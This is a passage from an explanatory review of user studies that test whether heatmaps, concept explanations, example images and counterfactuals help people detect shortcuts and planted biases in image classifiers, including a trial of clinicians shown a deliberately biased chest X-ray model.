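| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
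| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An inspector who knows about the tag and looks at tagged images will see it highlighted in the heatmaps. The heatmaps fail for the blur, which has no clear outline to highlight. They also tend to highlight the tag when the model ignores it. The similarity between heatmaps of normal models and the ideal heatmap of a faulty one was 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model directly before deciding whether to reject it.

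The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods they are below 0.4, which is only weak similarity on the team's scale, so the faulty model's heatmaps did differ from the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues still take the values to show that heatmaps of untagged images give no warning of the tag. The difference helps a person only if it looks like a fault. Someone inspecting a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and two normal models trained from different random seeds would also produce somewhat different heatmaps.

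The other two formats had the same difficulty. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user supplied that mark as a concept, but it missed the blur. When the user tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints, the team could not statistically distinguish faulty models' scores from normal models' scores. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction worked if the user started from a tagged image, since the top-ranked images then tended to have tags too.

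Software might identify the right concept so that people don't have to. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In tests, several segmentation algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur, so a global explanation built from such segments would often omit the shortcut.

### Two hundred people, warned and not warned

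For their study of users, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or rankings of training images, while a control condition showed only the predictions. The team warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings of how likely participants were to recommend each model, on a scale from 1 to 5:

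| | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Ranking of training images | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| Predictions only (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

† The team marks this result as statistically significant.

Participants who had no warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with every kind of explanation, and 4 with predictions alone. The team doesn't count a 3, the middle of the scale, as rejection, and an undecided engineer may well let the model through. But the explanations moved the ratings in the right direction. Heatmaps and TCAV scores also left the normal model's median at 4, so they helped people tell the two models apart to some extent. The ranking of training images didn't help with this, because participants who saw it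 gave both models a median of 3. These results are a little less bleak than the paper's summary that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

The medians show only part of how the groups differed. The team's tests compare means, so SmoothGrad's median of 4 for the normal model can be marked as significant even though the control group's median is also 4. A one-point shift in a median could come from a few people answering differently or from many.

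Among the warned participants, only those with TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. They gave the normal model a 3, the same as the control group. TCAV may have had an advantage here because it gives a named concept a score for the whole class, which leaves a warned participant less to work out. The median rating from heatmap users stayed at 3 despite the warning. In theory, a warning helps most when people can find the images with the suspicious feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who suspect a visible mark to compute heatmaps for images that contain it and for the class associated with it. The warned control group rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, 4 against 3, as the warning alone gave them no way to tell which model it applied to.

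### A classifier that reads what people cannot

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these results suggest. They first criticised the three measures. In a toy test, the known-signal measure gave heatmaps of random noise a score of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for an ideal heatmap. The measures also use different units for different explanation formats, so they cannot show whether heatmaps are better than concepts.

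Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier. For each planted mark, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means guessing. The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were perfect, its average loss in bits would be

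loss = 1 − D(explanations of faulty models, explanations of clean models)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were too far from perfect for this to hold, so the team reports accuracy.

The experiments used simple computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted mark.

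| Dataset and mark | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The most surprising scores come from images that had no mark and belonged to a class unrelated to the mark. For these images in 3dshapes, the classifier could still detect from the heatmap whether the model had the shortcut, with at least 98% accuracy. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing obvious in the heatmaps that a person might use. This supports the doubt about the cause-for-concern values, because heatmaps of unmarked images can differ systematically between faulty and clean models.

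The classifier had an advantage over an inspector because it was trained on 140 labelled models, half of which had the same shortcut it later had to detect. An engineer with one model and an unknown shortcut can't assemble such a collection, because she doesn't know which shortcut to plant. She could plant many kinds and hope that the classifier generalises to hers, but these experiments don't test that. They do show that people can fail to find a shortcut even when the explanations contain enough information to detect it.

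### Heatmaps with an obvious message

If people fail because the evidence is too subtle, they should do better when it is obvious. An earlier experiment in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) is relevant here. The researchers asked 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a fairly accurate model's prediction, and some saw a heatmap beside it.

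The predictions always came from the same model, but the heatmaps varied by group. One group saw the model's own heatmaps, which mostly highlighted the areas around the eyes and lines on the face. Another group saw heatmaps from a second model with a planted shortcut. In its training photographs, older people had brighter backgrounds, and its heatmaps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

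| What participants saw | Average error of their guesses (years) | How reasonable the explanations seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the shortcut model's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The team measured trust by how close each participant's guess was to the model's prediction. Neither trust nor accuracy differed significantly between the three heatmap groups, although the study had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year in average error. Some participants noticed the problem. One described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the model was poor at recognising faces but that its age estimates sounded mostly right, and accepted its predictions.

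That second participant was acting reasonably, because the predictions came from a sound model and the instructions gave its accuracy. Hiding the accuracy from some participants did not significantly change the result. The experiment shows that people can notice a strange pattern without acting on it, and that a bad heatmap does little to stop them from accepting a good prediction. It does not show whether participants would have approved the shortcut model if they had seen its predictions on new photographs.

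Chu and colleagues also tested a global explanation, a list of the regions the model used most, which they compiled by counting regions in 200 heatmaps by hand. Participants who saw this list without any predictions guessed ages 1.2 years more accurately than unaided participants, while individual heatmaps without predictions made little difference. The list told people where to look when guessing an age, so this result shows that it helped them do the task, not that it helped them detect the model's faults.

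Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people to choose between two models meant to detect buses and trains, and drew heatmaps designed to give the answer away. They trained one model properly and the other on wrong labels, with cars, vans and trucks in place of the buses and trains. They recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. After studying 32 examples, participants said which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

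Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or from Grad-CAM, which produces coarser highlights. Others saw artificial "oracle" heatmaps, which the team drew so that the difference between the two models' highlights always indicated the better model. For instance, if one model detected a bus and the other did not, the oracle heatmaps highlighted a vehicle for the first and some other object for the second.

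| Heatmaps | Accuracy, with heatmaps during study only | Accuracy, with heatmaps during study and test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 48.9% ± 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 66.7% ± 9.8 |
| Oracle | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 75.6% ± 8.9 |

Without heatmaps, accuracy was 67.8% ± 9.7 (all ranges are 95% confidence intervals). None of the differences from this figure was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But each condition had only about six people, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit. The result is more informative about the oracle than about the real heatmaps, because one might have expected an explanation that contains the answer to every question to produce nearly perfect scores even in a small group.

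In their written comments about the models, 41.7% of participants with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps and 12.5% of those with real ones. Yet the participants with oracle heatmaps did not choose significantly better. In a second task, participants had to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Of those without heatmaps, 83.3% mentioned that blurring left negative answers unchanged, but only 12.5% of those with real heatmaps did. Im and colleagues suggest that reading the heatmaps one by one may have kept people from noticing simple overall patterns. If so, per-instance explanations can make it harder to notice such patterns, which is the most important step in detecting an unknown shortcut.

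The faulty model in this study was trained on wrong labels, and the team notes that it did not examine spurious correlations. A model that detects cars when it should detect buses makes many visible mistakes on ordinary test images, whereas a model that relies on a spurious correlation may make very few.

### Correcting a model one explanation at a time

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects a model's wrong explanations rather than having to approve or reject the model. Software shows the person a series of predictions with local explanations and uses the corrections to improve the model. Someone inspecting the pneumonia model would mark the tag as irrelevant each time a heatmap highlighted it. She would not have to notice that tags kept appearing, because the software would accumulate her corrections.

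This only works if people's corrections stay good. Earlier research raised the concern that people who see many errors early on might come to distrust the model, while people who see many successes might accept later errors. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box where a fictitious face detector had supposedly found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

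In the first experiment, the detector's box was correct in 60% of the 40 photographs, and the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly spread, depending on the participant's group. Participants' final boxes covered about 76% of the true face area on average, 88% in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. Their boxes overlapped with the detector's by 80% when it was correct and by 18% when it was wrong, so people were not simply accepting the detector's boxes. The order of the errors mattered only slightly. On difficult photographs where the detector was wrong, the overlap was 19% for people who saw most of the errors early and 24% for the other two groups. The second experiment had two sessions with a fake update to the detector between them, and the detector's record in the first session had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with it in the second.

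These results support the corrections, but the task was easier than finding a shortcut. Everyone knows what a face is, and a box that misses it is wrong regardless of what the detector does on other images. The errors also had no common cause to discover. Pesenti and colleagues therefore show that laypeople can correct explanations one at a time when they can see the right answer in the image. To correct a heatmap that highlights a chest drain, they would need medical knowledge, and they could not correct it at all if the software never showed them an image with the shortcut.

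### Clinicians with a biased model

The largest test with professionals measured whether heatmaps keep a biased model from misleading clinicians when they diagnose patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

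Clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. They were randomly assigned to see only the predictions (231 people) or heatmaps as well (226 people). One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the trial. Another linked being overweight with heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bone in the older patients.

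| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The biased model lowered accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have undone more than half of it or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions with heatmaps were still significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

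Part of the reason may be that a heatmap marks a location in the image, while the fault here concerned the patient's age. A clinician who saw highlights on the bones had to infer that low bone density suggests old age, that the model was therefore using age, and that it was giving age too much weight. The third inference is not obvious, because older people are more prone to pneumonia. A rule such as "if the patient is 80 or over, the model predicts pneumonia" would have spared clinicians the first two, but the trial included no rules. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, mixed in with others, and had to diagnose patients rather than inspect a model. The trial therefore measures how clinicians act on single cases, under conditions in which few could have discovered the pattern.

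Researchers have also run many smaller studies of clinicians, before and after the Michigan trial. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 of them, 23 of which appeared in 2025. The median study had ten clinicians, and the largest had 118 participants. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

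Most of these studies asked whether clinicians liked and trusted the explanations, and they usually did. Of the 33 studies that measured trust explicitly, 24 found that explanations increased it. More trust may make clinicians less likely to catch a faulty model. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the model's prediction in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong. The other found that more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. The study with mixed results found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The six studies mostly tested wrong predictions in general, so they provide only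 indirect evidence about shortcuts.

Clinicians at work may also respond less to a model than clinicians in a survey. In the only real-time deployment among the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rated as least prone to bias, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. Physicians who ignore an accurate model would presumably ignore a biased one too, which would limit both the benefit and the harm. The two studies that found a safety benefit both used explanations designed to prevent uncritical acceptance. One used "frictional" AI, which makes it harder to accept a prediction without thinking, and the other gave clinicians contrasting explanations to weigh.

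## Experiments with images: heatmaps against concepts

A clinician who follows a biased model may have missed the pattern in the explanations, or may have seen it and not considered it a problem. Researchers can separate these possibilities with simpler experiments, in which they show people explanations of an image classifier, then ask them to predict its output on new images or name the features it uses. Participants don't have to judge whether the model is good, so the results depend mainly on whether they noticed how it works.

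### Learning to predict a model

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks. They removed those who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check, which left about 240 people for each task.

In each of three rounds, every participant studied five images with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on seven new images. Most groups also saw one kind of heatmap on the five training images. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because a heatmap can reveal the prediction without helping people understand the model. Participants could look back at the training images, so the test did not depend on memory.

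A baseline group, used for comparison, saw only images and predictions. A second comparison group, the control, saw maps of whatever stood out visually in each image, computed by an algorithm that didn't use the model. If any colourful map made people pay more attention, the control group would have improved too.

One task used images of huskies and wolves and a model that classified them by the background, much like the model in the 2016 trust study. Most people know roughly what a wolf looks like, which could help them guess the output of a reasonably accurate model, so the team chose images that the model got wrong half the time. A participant who simply named the animal would match the model 50% of the time, and only someone who had learned something about the model could reliably do better.

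The team's measure of success, which they call Utility, compares people who trained with explanations to people who trained without them:

Utility = P(person predicts the model's output, after training with explanations) / P(person predicts the model's output, after training without them)

The published scores combine all three rounds. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The highest possible score depends on the baseline group's accuracy. In the husky and wolf task, that accuracy averaged 61.6%, so perfect predictions would have scored 1.62.

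| What participants saw | Husky and wolf | Two plant families (leaves) | Kit fox and red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain saliency | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |

† Significantly better than the baseline.

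In the husky and wolf task, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted the model's output 82% of the time, 21 percentage points more than the baseline group. Plain saliency, which displays the raw gradient for every pixel, scored only 1.06. Colin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the feature. Plain saliency breaks a large area such as a snowy background into scattered specks, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion (which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes) highlight broad areas.

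The leaf results support this account. The model seemed to use the leaves' edges or veins, and plain saliency did as well as any other method, while Grad-CAM's patches were too coarse to pick out such thin lines. Choosing the right heatmap therefore requires knowing roughly how large the shortcut is, which is difficult when the shortcut is unknown. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks.

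The usual automatic tests of heatmaps would not have helped with the choice. They remove the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and measure how far the model's output falls, to check whether the heatmap is faithful. Colin and colleagues found that the methods that did well on these tests were not the ones that helped people. If anything, methods that scored higher helped people less.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

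No heatmap helped with the foxes. The team attributes this to heatmaps showing people where to look but not what matters there. If a heatmap of a kit fox highlights the ears, the reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour. This hardly matters with snow, because anyone who looks at the highlighted area can immediately tell snow from grass.

To test the idea, the team took the most highlighted patches from each class and measured how similar they looked, using a metric designed to approximate human judgements. Similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. The team concluded that heatmaps may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity.

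The leaf results don't quite fit, because Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 there, slightly above every fox score, and still helped people significantly. The failure on foxes may also have a simpler explanation. The team chose this pair because the model often confuses the two species, and its errors may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures. Even so, the distinction between "where" and "what" fits the results of Adebayo and colleagues, whose heatmaps revealed a hospital tag but not a blurred background.

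### How CRAFT finds concepts

Several of the same researchers then built a method to identify what the model sees in an image, which heatmaps don't show. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a model labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does little to explain the mistake. CRAFT finds two influential concepts in the image, dirt and ski trousers. Both are common in the model's "shovel" pictures, the trousers because people wear them to clear snow from their driveways.

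The method starts by collecting images that the model assigns to a class, whatever their true labels. Fel and colleagues stress that using only correctly classified images could hide biases. It then cuts the images into crops and runs them through the first part of the network, which turns each crop into a row of non-negative numbers called activations. Stacking the rows gives a table A, which CRAFT approximates as the product of two smaller tables:

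A ≈ U Wᵀ, choosing U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0 to minimise ½‖A − U Wᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept, a pattern of activations that recurs across crops. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Because no entry can be negative, the method can only build a crop by adding concepts, which tends to produce concepts people can recognise. To present a concept, CRAFT shows the crops that contain the most of it. If these crops look unrelated, the method can take the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to split the concept into parts.

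A concept that people recognise may still play no part in the prediction. CRAFT therefore measures importance by turning concepts down at random. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all the other concepts stay fixed) ] / Var(Y)

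This is the share of the variation in the output that would remain if only concept i could vary. If the output were 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept would contribute nine times as much variance as the second, so their indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. A concept that has no effect on the output scores zero. The calculation changes activations inside the network, not the image, so a high score shows that the model uses this pattern of activations. The viewer still has to work out from the crops what the pattern means.

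The explanation so far is global. For a single image, CRAFT estimates how much of each concept the image contains and traces each concept back to the pixels, producing a heatmap for each. A viewer can then see which part of the photograph counts as "snow".

### Global concepts with and without maps

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with people on the same three tasks. One group saw only the global concepts, and a second saw the global concepts and the concept maps for each training image. A third group saw concepts from ACE, the older method that groups similar image segments.

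| Explanation | Scope | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Kit fox and red fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | Per-instance | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE concepts | Global | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT concepts | Global | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT concepts and maps | Both | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

This experiment gives the cleanest comparison of scope among those with images, because two groups saw the same global concepts from the same model and only one also saw heatmaps. In the husky and wolf task, people who saw only the concepts correctly predicted the model's output 85% of the time, compared with 94% for people who also saw heatmaps. No group saw heatmaps without the concepts, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done with heatmaps alone.

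The global concepts did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 85% against 82%. The sampling argument predicts a small gap here, because every photograph has a background and so a global summary saves people little searching. Nobody ran a version of the experiment with a rare cue.

The gap between the two global concept methods, ACE (1.15) and CRAFT (1.38), was larger, so how well a method extracts its concepts can matter more than whether the explanation is global or per-instance. On the fox images, showing people "what" as well as "where" did not help. All the concept groups scored below the baseline, which weakens the claim that heatmaps had failed there because they lacked "what" information.

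People were not randomly assigned to see heatmaps or concepts, because the baseline and heatmap scores come from the earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues. This weakens the comparison. The new groups were also small. In the husky and wolf task, 32 people saw concepts with maps, 22 saw concepts alone and 22 saw ACE.

### VisionLogic and a conflicting result

A different team, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison in *VisionLogic* and found that CRAFT did not help. They recruited 531 people on the platform Prolific, of whom 465 passed the screening, and compared ACE and CRAFT with their own method, VisionLogic.

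VisionLogic begins at the last layer of the network, where the score for each class is a weighted sum of features. For each image it adds up the features in order of their contribution and stops as soon as the sum gives the model's original prediction. This usually takes only a few features, with a median of one for a common network called ResNet-50. The method then sets a threshold for each feature and class, above which the feature counts as active. (For features that work through negative values, the threshold is an upper limit.)

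VisionLogic finds out what a feature responds to by using a heatmap of that feature to propose an image region, then blurring the region. If the feature stays active, the method tries a larger region, and it stops when blurring turns the feature off. The other methods do not test image regions in this way.

| | Husky and wolf | Otter and beaver | Kit fox and red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 68% | 89% | 86% |
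| Utility of control maps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Utility of ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Utility of CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Utility of VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition, including the baseline. For otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not the baseline, which left little room for improvement. Again, none of the explanations helped with the foxes.

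CRAFT's score of 0.89 does not show that it did harm. Geng and colleagues used rank-based tests because the scores were too skewed for the standard ones, and they found no significant difference between CRAFT and the baseline. CRAFT users scored 7.7 percentage points lower than the baseline group, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, of roughly 17 points lower to 2 points higher.

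Chance can't explain the conflict with the original CRAFT study, where users scored 33 points above the baseline. Some difference between the two experiments must explain it, and there are several possibilities.

| Husky and wolf task | Fel and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What CRAFT users saw | Example crops of each concept, with concept maps | Boxes drawn on the training images |
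| Training images per round | 5, 5 and 5 | 5, 10 and 15 |
| CRAFT users | 32 | 35 |
| Baseline group | Taken from the earlier heatmap study | 25 new participants |
| Platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| Accuracy without explanations | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy with CRAFT | 94.5% | 60.5% |

The most likely cause is how the explanations were displayed. Geng and colleagues presented all three methods as boxes around regions of the training images, so that differences in display would not affect the comparison. But CRAFT depends heavily on its display. Viewers can identify a concept from a gallery of crops that all show snow, but not from a box on one photograph. Boxes also mark backgrounds poorly, since any box large enough to hold most of the snow will probably contain the wolf too. The participants therefore judged CRAFT's choice of regions without the global explanation that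 had helped people before.

Differences in the images may also have contributed. Geng and colleagues reran every method on adapted datasets, replacing the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. The fox task became much easier. People without explanations predicted the model's output 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the study by Colin and colleagues. If the model had been wrong on half the images, naming the right species would have scored only 50%, so in the new version either the model was wrong less often or its answers were much easier to guess in some other way. The extra training images should have made CRAFT more helpful, so they can't explain its failure.

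The VisionLogic result has a similar gap. No group saw boxes from the same feature heatmaps without the blurring test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test was what helped. A comparison in the paper suggests that the test is not very strict. On ResNet-50, blurring the proposed regions switched off 89.9% of the features, but blurring randomly placed rectangles of similar area switched off 81.4%. The accepted regions covered a median of 46% of the image. A region also passes if blurring it switches off the feature, even when the model's prediction stays the same.

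The new data help gauge how sure one can be that the maps added anything in the original CRAFT study. In the husky and wolf task of Geng and colleagues, the standard deviation between people in the CRAFT group was about 18 points. If the original participants varied as much, the 10-point advantage of concepts with maps over concepts alone would have a 95% interval from about zero to 19 points. People who score near 100% can't vary that much, so the true interval is probably narrower, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain. Both teams also found that their own method worked best, so a comparison by researchers who developed none of the methods would be useful.

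### Invented animals with planted biases

Photographs make it hard to know exactly what a model relies on. To control this, *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduced software that draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, out of eight blocks each. The animals are defined by their legs, which point inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. A few numbers set the legs, the colour of the animal and background, the shape of the blocks and the posture in each picture.

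A researcher plants a bias by making one of these numbers depend on the animal. In the team's sample code, for example, Peekies turn by a random angle between −45 and 0 degrees and Stretchies by an angle between 0 and 45 degrees. The ranges for the legs overlap a little, so a few animals are impossible to classify by their legs. A model can gain accuracy on these animals by using the bias.

In a pilot study, 30 people looked at a large grid of example pictures, sorted into five columns by the model's score, with no other explanation. Of these people, 83% correctly said that the model used the legs, but only 43% found a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. The researchers wanted biases of about this difficulty, so that a good explanation could help more people find them.

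In the main study of *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) planted two kinds of bias. Colour gave extra information about the animal when the legs were ambiguous, with more Stretchies in red and more Peekies in blue, but gradually became random as the legs became clearer. The blocks were mostly cubes on obvious Peekies and mostly round on obvious Stretchies, but their shape was random on ambiguous animals, so it gave the model no information beyond the legs. Background and posture were unrelated to which animal was shown.

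The team then measured how much the model relied on each attribute by changing only that attribute and counting how often the prediction flipped. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's score change that a linear effect of the attribute explains. A value near zero means that changing the attribute doesn't move the score in a consistent direction.

The team analysed answers from 192 of the 240 participants, all of whom had academic degrees. Each participant saw the grid of examples, counterfactuals or concepts, and said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Guessing would be right half the time.

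| Attribute | Predictions flipped | R² | Correct with examples | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (genuine feature) | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (planted) | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (planted) | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
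| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All attributes | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

With the concept explanations, participants did worse than guessing on every attribute. The explanations came from a factorisation method related to CRAFT, and participants saw five concepts, each with example images that had the relevant region highlighted. An animal's colour, shape and legs all belong to the same blocks, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them matters. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The concepts marked a place without showing what mattered about it, which is the weakness that CRAFT's designers saw in heatmaps.

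Concepts could still help people find shortcuts. The concepts in this study correlated only weakly with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34), and nobody tested CRAFT on these animals. But the contrast with the wolves suggests a limit. An image crop can show snow or a hospital tag by itself, but it can't show an animal's colour without its shape. To isolate colour, a concept gallery would have to show animals that share a colour and differ in everything else.

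The example grid did well for such a simple tool, but its best result may overstate how well it shows what a model relies on. 93% of participants correctly said that block shape was relevant, far more than found the colour bias, although the model relied more on colour. Shape was correlated with leg position in the data, so the columns of a grid sorted mainly by leg position would go from cubes to round blocks even if the model ignored shape. Participants may have noticed this correlation in the images and inferred that the model relied on shape. The study included no model that ignored shape, so it can't show how often people would have wrongly called shape relevant.

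### Counterfactuals and very small changes

A counterfactual isolates the effect of the model better than a sorted grid. Sixt and colleagues used a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into features z and computes the image's score as wᵀz + b. Moving the features along the weights, from z to z + αw, changes the score by exactly αwᵀw, and running the network backwards turns the new features into a picture. Each participant saw rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other.

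Counterfactuals did not significantly change overall accuracy compared with the example grid, but they made people significantly better at finding the leg and colour biases and significantly worse at dismissing the background. The team had not planned these single-attribute comparisons in advance. The pictures were partly responsible for these differences, because they changed the background much less than the other two attributes. As measured by a second network trained to read the attributes from an image, background colour changed by 0.045 over a typical row, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for the legs.

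Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 thought it was relevant, and others thought it was too slight to matter. Putting a number on each attribute's change might have prevented this disagreement, since the background changed only a tenth as much as the colour.

Some mistakes had nothing to do with the format. Many participants reasoned that if colour mattered, every Peeky would be blue, so they ruled colour out when they saw a single red one. Most of them missed the bias. Others accepted that a model could rely on colour without following it every time, and they handled exceptions better. Real shortcuts are rarely perfect either, so people who expect a rule without exceptions will dismiss many of them.

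Example images also helped people more than heatmaps did in a study with real photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a model's label for a picture was correct. Some of the pictures contained subtle changes designed to fool the model. On everyday objects and animals, people who saw the three most similar training images were right 76.1% of the time. Those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 72.6% of the time, practically the same as those who saw only the model's confidence (72.4%).

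A heatmap that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, no explanation helped people more than the confidence score did, and the similar training images made people significantly worse at the task. But this task is quite different from finding a shortcut, because people can often tell whether a label is right by looking at the picture, without knowing how the model arrived at it.

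### Predicting a model and judging its features

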